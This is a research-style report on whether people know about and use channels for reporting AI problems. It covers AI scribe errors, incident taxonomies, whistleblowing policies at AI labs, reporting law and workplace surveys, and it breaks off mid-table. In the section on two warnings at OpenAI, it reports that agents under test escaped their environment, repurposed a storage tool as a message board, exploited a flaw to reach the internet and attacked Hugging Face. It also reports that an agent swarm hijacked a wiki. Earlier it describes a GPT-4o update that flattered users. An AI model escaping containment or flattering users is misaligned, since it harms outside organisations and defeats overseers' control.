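# Awareness and use of channels for reporting AI problems

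## What does it mean to report an AI problem, and who is in a position to do it?

Reporting an AI problem means telling someone who can act on it that an AI system has failed, or could fail, in a harmful way. Four groups of people notice such failures: employees of the companies that build AI systems, workers who use AI tools in their jobs, outside researchers who test the systems, and ordinary users. Companies, public bodies and volunteers have set up many channels for their reports, including staff hotlines, bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws), public incident databases and the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. Aviation and medicine have long used incident reports to learn from accidents, but the practice is still new in AI. A failure gets reported only if someone sees it, understands that an AI system caused it, knows where to send a report and decides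 to send one.

### One missing word, four observers

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts notes and letters from it. Clinicians in England's health service use 27 different ones. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some other conditions. The scribe left out "null", and the patient heard that they had the damage.

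The patient, much like an ordinary chatbot user, has only the output. To spot the mistake, the patient needs some idea of what the letter should have said, and may also need to know that software was involved. In polling for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch, England's statutory patient watchdog, nearly 90% of the 2,795 adults who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of any scribe being used. Some of their doctors presumably didn't use one, so the figure does not measure how often scribe use was concealed.

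A patient who notices an error in an AI scribe's notes can report it to the clinic. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes the case of Rebecca Green, who read in a urologist's letter that she was microdosing a drug she had never taken. She complained, and the urologist apologised and corrected the letter. It is less clear where to report problems outside the clinic, and Healthwatch has asked regulators to specify which body should be told about problems with scribes.

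The doctor was in the room and can compare the draft with what happened. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires whoever uses a scribe to check its notes before adding them to the record. But a doctor who catches the error may just type the word back in, which corrects that record but does not inform the scribe's maker. To report the error, the doctor would have to write to the supplier or use the employer's own safety system. The medicines and devices regulator is a less obvious place to report it, since it has not classified scribes as medical devices, so they do not undergo the safety testing that devices do before use. Australia's regulator was still reviewing the matter in July 2026, when *'Little oversight'* (Attwooll, 2026) described official unease about it in newly released government papers.

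An outside researcher can run the same kind of consultation repeatedly, which a patient or clinician cannot do. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint by Sebastian Fox and three co-authors, who put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, which involved no real patient, a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. The scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. Fox and his co-authors published their findings but identified the products only as A, B and C, so a clinic cannot tell from those labels whether its own scribe is at fault.

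An engineer at the scribe's maker would probably never see the patient's letter, but might see test results and complaints from many clinics and notice that the software tends to lose negations. The engineer can then take the concern to a manager, a safety team or a hotline, and in serious cases to an authority or the press. Insiders often notice something less definite than a missing word. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers remarked that an update to the GPT-4o model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. The company's other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The people deciding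 on the launch had heard the testers' remarks, but there was no recognised kind of problem to file them under.

Each of these people may know a different part of what happened, so there is reason to take reports from all of them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give an example from aviation, where one study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that others had also filed. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, each for a different class of aviation employee. Nothing comparable exists for AI, where the people with relevant knowledge are, if anything, more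 scattered.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

Whether a channel will take a report often depends on what sort of thing the report describes. The examples here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example with an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| AI flaw | A property of an AI system that could cause harm or break its stated rules, whether or not harm has followed | The software tends to drop negations |
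| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | A spoken phrase makes the scribe reveal another patient's notes |
| AI incident | An event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm | A patient takes the wrong drug because of a faulty note |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The doctor spots the wrong drug before signing |
| Reporting channel | Any route set up to receive reports of problems, such as a hotline, web form, email address, feedback button or public database | The supplier's error-report form |

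A flaw is a lasting problem that can cause many incidents. The software's tendency to drop "null" can persist through thousands of consultations, and each time it harms a patient is a separate incident.

Not everyone defines these terms this way. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to real-world events that have resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* that the two best-known public databases also differ. The AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news articles, includes "near harm" in its definition of an incident. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, separately classifies events that could plausibly lead to an incident as "hazards". A wrong drug that the doctor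 catches in time would therefore be an incident in the first database and a hazard in the second.

This is a nuisance for someone analysing the data, but it can stop someone with a problem from reporting it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems and found that four accept only vulnerabilities: Anthropic's, Google's, one of OpenAI's two, and that of CERT, a coordination centre for software security. The US cybersecurity agency CISA takes security incidents. An AI scribe that drops a word without any attacker involved fits none of these. Google's programme lists four kinds of prompt attack (input written to make a model misbehave) and accepts three of them, sending reports about harmful content elsewhere. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would consider the scribe's error, but neither can fix the scribe.

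A researcher or patient who chooses the wrong form has to start again with another, and some will not bother. It is hard to say how many reports are lost this way. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations but did not count rejected or abandoned reports, so their work is better evidence of the confusion than of its effects. They propose a single form for flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, so that reporters would not have to know the difference between these terms. Its first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material, which can be a crime merely to possess. The answers determine the later questions and help the reporter choose recipients.

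Legislators have also set narrow limits on who must report and what they must report. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require only a handful of frontier developers to report, and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. An erroneous medical letter falls far below that threshold.

### The funnel from problem to record

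Even a report that fits a reporting channel must pass through six filters to enter a public incident database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The filters apply to the scribe as follows.

1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody could detect it. A patient who believes the false diagnosis detects nothing.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. One patient who pointed out a misdiagnosis in an AI summary told Healthwatch that the explanation offered was a typo. Green's urologist could say only that the error seemed to come from dictation or transcription.
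3. Recording: a record of the harm comes into being and survives. If the clinic overwrites the faulty letter and keeps no copy, the evidence goes with it.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches someone who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report, which in practice usually means that a journalist has written about the case.
6. Scope: the report meets the database's definition of an incident.

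Six biases affect reports along this path: visibility, detection, incentives to disclose, media salience, geography and language, and the victim's ability to speak out. Mengesha and colleagues argue that these biases operate across the stages and multiply, though they do not assign each one to a stage or measure its size. If one kind of harm passed each of six filters 80% of the time and another kind 50% of the time, about 26% of the first kind would end up in the database and under 2% of the second. A moderate gap at each step would thus produce a seventeenfold difference.

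The harms most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and plainly AI-related, with an articulate English-speaking victim. A US chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral is the typical case. Claims of algorithmic bias that end up in court have a middling chance of being reported. The least likely are harms such as those from a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. This ranking is a reasoned judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the sources, which are mainly news.

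The fourth filter, "someone who reports it," is too coarse to show who reports, because it combines two conditions. The observer has to know of a channel and then choose to use it. An invented example shows the effect of separating these conditions. It starts with 1,000 problems, with one observer each, and ignores lost records and everything that happens after filing.

| Stage | Share that passes | Problems left |
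|---|---|---|
| Problems that occur | – | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 60% | 600 |
| The observer recognises an AI failure | 50% | 300 |
| The observer knows a channel | 30% | 90 |
| The observer files a report | 40% | 36 |

None of these rates is unrealistic, yet fewer than 4% of the problems lead to a report. Doubling awareness from 30% to 60% would double the reports to 72 if the other rates hold. But the filing rate may fall, because people who already know a channel have perhaps gone looking for one, and those who learn of it from a poster may care less. If the 90 newly aware observers filed at half the old rate, the total would be 54.

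The example also assumes that only one person observes each problem, but having more observers makes a report more likely. Someone who has recognised an AI failure has a 12% chance of both knowing a channel and using it (0.3 × 0.4). If three people independently recognised each of the 300 problems, the chance that at least one of them would report it would be 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%, and about 96 problems would reach a channel. The gain would be smaller in practice because the three are seldom independent, since colleagues share the same ignorance of the hotline and the same worries about their boss.

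### Existence, awareness and use

The last rows of that table separate three questions that people often treat as one, though each needs a different kind of evidence: whether a channel exists, whether the people who could use it know about it, and whether they use it.

Whether a channel exists is the easiest thing to establish, since anyone can look for the form. A government can also require one. Wei and Heim cite a Chinese regulation of August 2023 that requires providers of generative AI services to create channels through which users can report problems. But requiring a channel doesn't make people aware of it. Many of the AI flaw researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues had not known that OpenAI and Anthropic both take reports from outsiders. The awareness rate is the share of a channel's potential users who know it exists and can find it, and the only way to measure it is to ask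 them.

Measuring the use of reporting channels means dividing the number of reports by some total, and the result depends heavily on which total is chosen. The reporting rate can mean the share of people who noticed a problem who reported it, or the share of noticed problems that somebody reported. The two are equal when each problem has one observer, and in the invented example both are 6% (36 of 600). Counting only the 300 problems whose observers recognised an AI failure raises the rate to 12%, and counting only the 90 whose observers also knew of a channel raises it to 40%. A company could honestly publish any of these figures. Underreporting can likewise mean the number of problems that occurred but were not reported, here 964, or the number that were noticed but not reported, here 564.

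The number of reports alone also doesn't show why failures go unreported. Two companies could each have 300 recognised failures and 36 reports for different reasons. At the first, only 12% of observers know about the channel, and all of them file a report. At the second, everyone knows about it but only 12% file, perhaps because the others are afraid or expect nothing to come of it. An awareness campaign could greatly increase reporting at the first company but would not help at the second.

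## Do employees of AI companies know where to raise a concern?

The main US developers all say that their staff can report concerns internally, but none has published how many staff know how. The best available evidence is a set of interviews by a campaign group, which concluded that many insiders did not know or understand their company's system. The group has not said how many people it interviewed. California has since made developers notify some staff, so awareness may be higher now.

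### What the companies have set up

OpenAI has published the most detail on how its staff can raise concerns. Its Raising Concerns Policy, last revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and deliberate breaches of safety policy. Anyone who suspects it can go to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous spoken or written reports. When it released the policy, OpenAI (2026) said the line had run around the clock since April 2024. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these in everyday discussions of research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context, but staff can take them to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

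OpenAI also handles the two kinds of report differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance asks subject experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and does not consider it a formal investigation. The two categories can overlap. A launch that broke the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, would be a safety concern, and also misconduct if someone broke the rules on purpose. An employee may therefore know about the Integrity Line but not know how OpenAI will handle their report.

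*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), explains that the separate category for safety concerns is new. AIWI is a non-profit that advises insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It had criticised OpenAI's earlier three-page version for leaving unclear what would trigger an investigation. If the new category had existed in April 2025, the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off would at least have had a category to report that under.

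Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on managing dangerous models. A separate policy, which remains internal, covers other misconduct and breaches of the law. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first public version, under which staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. Anthropic has since added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

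The fullest account of reporting channels at Google, Meta and xAI is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies. Google's code of conduct lists the people staff can take concerns to and forbids retaliation. Meta's code does much the same and links to an integrity line, but only Meta personnel can see the underlying Whistleblower and Complaint Policy. Meta is also writing a procedure for AI risks, under which reports would ultimately go to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. xAI has stated publicly that its employees may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but has published little else on the subject.

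The institute mentions Microsoft, which is not among the nine companies, only as an example of a large firm that is open about its whistleblowing system and publishes annual statistics. Those statistics presumably cover the whole company, so they would not show whether its AI researchers know where to raise a concern.

### What outsiders can check

The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its quality score averages marks for 29 features of a good whistleblowing system, such as anonymous reporting and protection for contractors.

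| Company | What outsiders can read | People covered | Known only from the company's own answers | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | A broader internal policy on misconduct; protection for former staff and suppliers | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Employees and the extended workforce, such as contractors | Deadlines; protection for former staff and suppliers | 5.6 |
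| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services; more groups in the EU | That confidentiality clauses in contracts limit only public disclosure | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy, link to integrity line | Meta personnel | Most details of the whistleblower policy; the planned AI procedure | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement on going to government agencies | Employees | Almost everything else | 1.0 |
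| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's code of ethics | Employees | Nothing: no survey response | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy and an anonymous channel exist | Unclear | Nothing: no survey response | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | Unknown | Nothing: no survey response | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found | Unknown | Nothing: skipped these questions | 0.0 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a dedicated policy that is public, and Anthropic's covers only one kind of problem. Google considers its policy public because its code of conduct is public, but the institute disagrees because Google keeps the more detailed policies internal.

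The institute gives zero wherever it has no information, so a low score may mean that a channel is poor or only that its details aren't public. Some scores are also hard to reconcile with the evidence. OpenAI gets zero for two-way contact with anonymous reporters, although its policy says Compliance can put questions to them through the Integrity Line without learning who they are. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's, so the ranking of the top three means very little.

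Survey answers are weaker evidence than a published policy, as xAI's changing answers show. In the July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI answered that it did not allow anonymous reports and that management had to approve any investigation. In the next survey, that winter, it answered that staff could report anonymously and that investigators could act independently, even against senior management. In July, reportable matters included credible safety concerns and pressure to compromise safety standards as well as breaches of the law, but the winter answers listed only breaches of the law. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or a different person may have filled in the form. An outsider cannot tell without a document to consult, and the 2026 index still relies on the winter answers.

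Google told the Future of Life Institute in the winter survey that it acknowledges reports within seven days and reaches an outcome within 90 days, and that people who report a concern may go to a regulator if it misses a deadline. These would be among the strongest promises in the industry, but Google has not published the policy containing them. In its summary at the time, the institute confirmed only that Google had supplied details of its timeframes.

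Employees can usually read internal policies that outsiders cannot, so they depend less on a company publishing its reporting policy to know where to raise a concern. Publication does help former employees, contractors without access to internal pages, and anyone who doesn't want to leave a record of having looked.

### What staff know

*AI Companies*, an AIWI campaign page, reports on AIWI's interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. A "large share" of the interviewees, across several companies, did not know of their employer's internal whistleblowing system or did not understand it. AIWI does not give the number of interviews or a breakdown by company.

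*Call on AI Companies*, AIWI's 2025 post launching the campaign, quotes an insider who said they were "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and uncomfortable about asking. That discomfort could keep awareness low even where the information is easy to find. AIWI also cites a former insider who said that managers automatically learned when someone took the whistleblowing training. If that is right, employees with a concern to raise would have the most reason to avoid the training.

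The interviews show that some insiders did not know where to raise a concern, but they cannot show what share did. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are unlikely to be typical, and every insider AIWI had spoken to supported its campaign to publish the policies. AIWI was also arguing for a position, though it volunteered that insiders had given it an "okay" impression of at least one company's system. The interviews are also getting old, since AIWI conducted them before the campaign began in July 2025, when OpenAI still had its three-page policy and Anthropic had published none.

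A more systematic attempt is under way. AIWI and Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the project, are surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questionnaire takes five minutes and an optional extension another ten. The questions deal with:

- which concerns people think they could raise;
- what stops them from speaking up;
- how their company evaluates concerns;
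- which channels they could use.

Respondents may skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI tells them it does not intend to rank companies, presumably so they aren't tempted to make their employer look good or bad.

It is hard to verify that anonymous respondents work at these companies. AIWI recruits through what it calls verified entry points, which give a first indication of where a respondent works. It then asks trivia questions that only an insider should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and removes contradictory responses. These checks would probably stop casual pranksters. They would be less effective against a former employee, or an insider who answered twice, since AIWI promises not to log IP addresses or use cookies. It also promises to collect no metadata, which appears to conflict with its plan to monitor metadata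 on how people complete the survey.

Even perfect verification would not prevent self-selection. Someone who has already worried about a safety problem is more likely to spend 15 minutes on the survey, and may know the reporting channels better or trust them less than their colleagues do. AIWI has no staff list, so it cannot draw a random sample, and its results could well overstate or understate awareness. As of December 2026, no results appear to have been published, and no representative measure of awareness at any frontier AI company has been found.

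The companies could easily measure how many of their employees know where to report a safety concern. A survey of 400 randomly chosen employees would usually come within five percentage points of the true figure. Some companies may already run one, but all nine in the index score zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, which includes tracking outcomes and reporters' satisfaction. On staff training, Meta scores ten and the other eight score zero, though this may mean only that the others did not describe their training. Training also doesn't show that employees remember what they were taught.

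Outsiders who try to ask employees may meet resistance. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, according to AIWI alone. AIWI had been asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a legal duty to make staff aware of reporting channels. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains that the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties.

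The law gives "covered employees" three things:

- **Protection.** A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53 itself.
- **A channel.** Large developers must let them report such matters internally and anonymously, and must send the reporter monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must receive a summary every quarter.
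- **Notice.** Developers must tell them of their rights, either through a notice on permanent display at work or in writing at least once a year.

Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product designer who comes across something alarming may not be covered, in which case the company need not give them the notice. OpenAI does not restrict who may use its anonymous line, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company treats all its employees as covered. But AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notice. OpenAI may do all three anyway, but an employee who relied on the policy would not know to expect them.

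*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises the definition of a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute, in one of several listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Still, SB 53 fills part of a gap in California law. Before it passed, the state's whistleblower statute protected only reports of law-breaking. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), written before SB 53 passed, describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model anyway. An employee fired for telling a government agency might have had no legal recourse, because it was unclear that the company had broken any law. Whether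 SB 53 would protect that employee depends partly on the scale of the threat. Bullock and Arnold put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, which on its own is far below the law's billion-dollar threshold.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers without such a threshold, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy in January 2026. Ganz and Koch also point out that some states do not consistently protect "duty speech", meaning disclosures that are part of someone's job. This weakness particularly affects safety researchers, because an employer could argue that a tester who reported a dangerous result was doing ordinary work and not whistleblowing.

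In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general Whistleblowing Directive to breaches of the Act. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, this protection starts in August 2026, which would mean it now applies. The Directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects current and former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers, and, in limited circumstances, people who go to the press. OpenAI has put these wider protections in an EU appendix to its policy, so two colleagues with the same concern may have different rights depending on where they work. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters are outside the EU and have to rely on British employment law.

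The EU's most specific text on making workers aware of reporting channels is its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year and making the policy easy to find, for instance on the company's website. A company that signed could arguably meet the code's aims in other ways.

Employees can also report concerns outside their company. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can submit a report in any official EU language, receive updates and answer the office's questions, all anonymously. Until the Act's own protection for whistleblowers began, they had to rely largely on this anonymity. It protects them less in a small team, where only three or four people could have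 known what the report contained.

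## Do employees of AI companies speak up, and what happens when they do?

Some employees of AI companies raise concerns, usually inside the company and sometimes through journalists, but no reliable survey has measured how often. General workplace surveys suggest that between half and three-quarters of employees who see misconduct report it. At OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, reports have been followed by outcomes ranging from a safer product to the loss of a job. These cases are not a reliable guide to what usually happens, because the public seldom hears about concerns that managers resolve quietly.

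### How often employees in general report misconduct

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organisation that helps companies run ethics programmes, has surveyed employees about conduct at work since 1994. For *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), ECI surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. About 65% had seen misconduct in the previous 12 months, and 72% of that group had reported it. Ethisphere, a company that measures corporate ethics, found less reporting. Its *Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) draws on more than 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies. Half of those who witnessed misconduct said they had not reported it.

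The gap may come largely from how the surveys counted reporting. ECI combined answers about 26 specific kinds of misconduct and probably counted anyone who reported at least one kind as having reported. If so, people who saw several problems had several chances to be counted. If an employee sees three problems and has a 35% chance of reporting each one, the chance of reporting at least one is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%. That is almost exactly ECI's figure, even though the employee leaves about two-thirds of problems unreported. A question about only the most recent problem would give 35% for the same behaviour.

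The samples differ too, though not in a way that obviously explains the gap. ECI's respondents belonged to an online survey panel. Ethisphere's work for companies whose culture it has measured, and those companies probably take reporting more seriously than most, which should have raised Ethisphere's figure rather than lowered it. ECI also gives a global median, the rate in the middle country, so small countries count as much as large ones. Latin America and the Caribbean, excluding Mexico, supplied a fifth of ECI's respondents but 15 of the 42 national rates.

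Respondents may also disagree about whether talking to their manager counts as a report. Among the organisations whose programmes Ethisphere examined, 99% have a web-based reporting tool and 95% have a hotline run by an outside firm. Yet the four options that employees choose most are their manager, human resources, their manager's manager and the ethics team, and about 60% of reports go to a person. An AI company that counted only hotline cases would therefore probably miss most of what its staff had raised.

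ECI called its 72% a record, four points higher than in 2020. The rise may partly reflect which countries ECI added, because its earlier trend reports covered only 10. ECI warns readers to keep this change in coverage in mind.

Both organisations asked people what they had done, which is better evidence of behaviour than asking what they would do or what they fear, although people may remember acting more bravely than they did. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a newer survey, reports that a third of the more than 1,000 Americans polled for the law firm feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. Respondents could have that fear without having seen misconduct. The poll does not imply that the other two-thirds would report it, because some people don't bother even when they feel safe, while others report despite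 being afraid.

The fear has some basis. In ECI's survey, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation after at least some of their reports. ECI's earlier research found that the first acts of retaliation come within three weeks of a report. These figures are based on what reporters perceived. Someone who misses a promotion may wrongly blame an old complaint, and a manager who punishes someone for complaining is unlikely to admit it.

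Much of what goes wrong in AI is also not clearly misconduct. Bribery or a false expense claim breaks a rule that most employees recognise, but an AI flaw may break no rule, and the person who notices it may have only a suspicion, like the OpenAI testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. The general surveys do not show whether staff would mention such a suspicion more readily, because doing so accuses nobody, or less readily, because they cannot prove it.

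### What people who build software and AI report

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a group closer to the people who build AI. The 217 software practitioners, including developers, data scientists and testers, came from more than 100 companies. The researchers recruited them in August 2024 and January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The survey covered all kinds of software and defined an "ethical concern" as any practice, decision or feature that could harm users or society.

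Just over half of the respondents, 123 of 217, said they had such concerns about their employer's software. Only these people answered the questions about acting on their concerns, and a few of them skipped some questions.

| Experience | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the company valued their opinions on ethical issues | 75 of 123 | 61% |
| Rarely or never gave their view to senior colleagues | 23 of 122 | 19% |
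| Rarely or never able to intervene | 30 of 121 | 25% |
| Rarely or never saw their view influence the product | 31 of 116 | 27% |

About four in five spoke to senior colleagues more than rarely. This is informal speaking up, not a reporting rate, because a tester who mentions half of the problems she sees is counted the same as one who mentions all of them. The groups are also small. Even in a random sample of 121 people, a result of 25% would be compatible with a true figure from about 17% to 33%, and Prolific's users are not a random sample of software workers.

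Practitioners who spoke up more often also tended to say that their views influenced the product (a correlation of 0.585, where 1 is the maximum). Speaking up more may increase people's influence, but it is at least as plausible that people speak up more when their managers listen.

Women spoke to senior colleagues more often than men, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel that the company valued their opinions. But the sample consists largely of two groups, 62 white men from the Global North and 61 Black women from the Global South, so it is very hard to separate the effects of sex, race and country. If staff at the large American and British AI labs resemble the first group more than the second, the overall figures may overstate how freely those staff speak.

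A 2023 study by Widder and colleagues let software practitioners decide what counted as an ethical concern, and their answers included military uses, surveillance and manipulative advertising. According to Olson and colleagues' summary, people who wanted to address a concern often had to rely on their own initiative to overcome obstacles in their organisation, and those with less financial security had less freedom to try. The study predates OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line and California's SB 53, so it is useful for understanding the industry before AI companies began to formalise reporting, but not for measuring what their staff do now.

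*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a more recent survey, by a firm called Movchan Agency, with more alarming results. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity, the company shares that make up much of the pay at many start-ups.

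It is unclear how many people Movchan surveyed, how it found them, whom it counted as an AI worker and who paid for the survey. The respondents might be researchers at a leading lab or people who add chatbots to shopping websites. Until those facts are known, the 82% figure is weak evidence about the companies that develop advanced AI.

Even with an excellent sample, the 82% would not give a reporting rate, because staying silent once in a career puts someone in that group, however often they have spoken up. Someone with a 90% chance of raising each concern has about an 81% chance of having stayed silent at least once after 16 concerns (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Counting people who have ever stayed silent exaggerates silence, just as counting people who have ever reported a problem exaggerates reporting. The imaginary employee with three problems and a 35% chance of reporting each would have a 96% chance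 of being counted as silent by the first method and a 73% chance of being counted as a reporter by the second.

Someone who stays silent in a meeting may still report the problem later, for example by writing to their manager. The headline was about safety, but the question also covered capability and accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an overconfident sales demonstration would have answered yes.

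### Two warnings at OpenAI

Individual cases cannot establish a rate either, but they show what happened after someone raised a concern. In the best-documented recent case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organisations.

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn them that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests meant to gauge the models' abilities and secure them. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened version of a New York Times article, reports that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees told the Times that OpenAI added no security measures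 afterwards.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. His reply appears in a Chinese-language summary of the Times article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). The reply is a general defence and does not explain what the executives did about these emails.

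Times reporters viewed the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warning, but the claim that nothing changed rests on the employees' own account. It is harder still to know whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI accepted in its technical report on the attack that some early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted an earlier response. For instance, its agents had turned a tool for storing software into a message board, and they later used an unknown flaw in the same tool to reach the internet. This supports the two employees' view that monitoring mattered, but it does not prove that they had foreseen the attack.

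The employees saw a problem, knew who could act on it and told them before anyone came to harm, so lack of awareness was not the obstacle. But an email to an executive lacks some of the safeguards of a formal channel. If the emails never reached Compliance, they bypassed its review by subject experts, and the people responsible for the release date judged the warning. Such conflicts also occur outside AI. In Olson and colleagues' survey, 22 practitioners said that release deadlines came first at their company, and 14 of them said that this interfered with ethical considerations.

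OpenAI's staff also knew more than the public on another occasion. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of the company's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that unnamed employees acknowledged having known about the incident for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, so outsiders learned of it through the press. The employees' knowledge does not mean that they failed to report the incident, since they may well have assumed that the right people already knew.

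OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The order of events alone does not show that anyone lost a job for raising a concern. The firings could still affect whether colleagues raise concerns, since those colleagues may know little more than the public about the reasons for them.

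### Six named whistleblowers

AIWI has compiled a larger collection of cases. It began with more than 70 and has so far published 22 that concern AI safety or the leading AI companies. Six involve named people, and in the other 16 anonymous sources spoke to journalists. AIWI worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment on the drafts, but did not contact the companies.

| Person and company | Concern | Internal channel first? | What followed, according to AIWI |
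|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Yes | Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocked her research on the risks of language models | Yes | Google reorganised its work on AI ethics |
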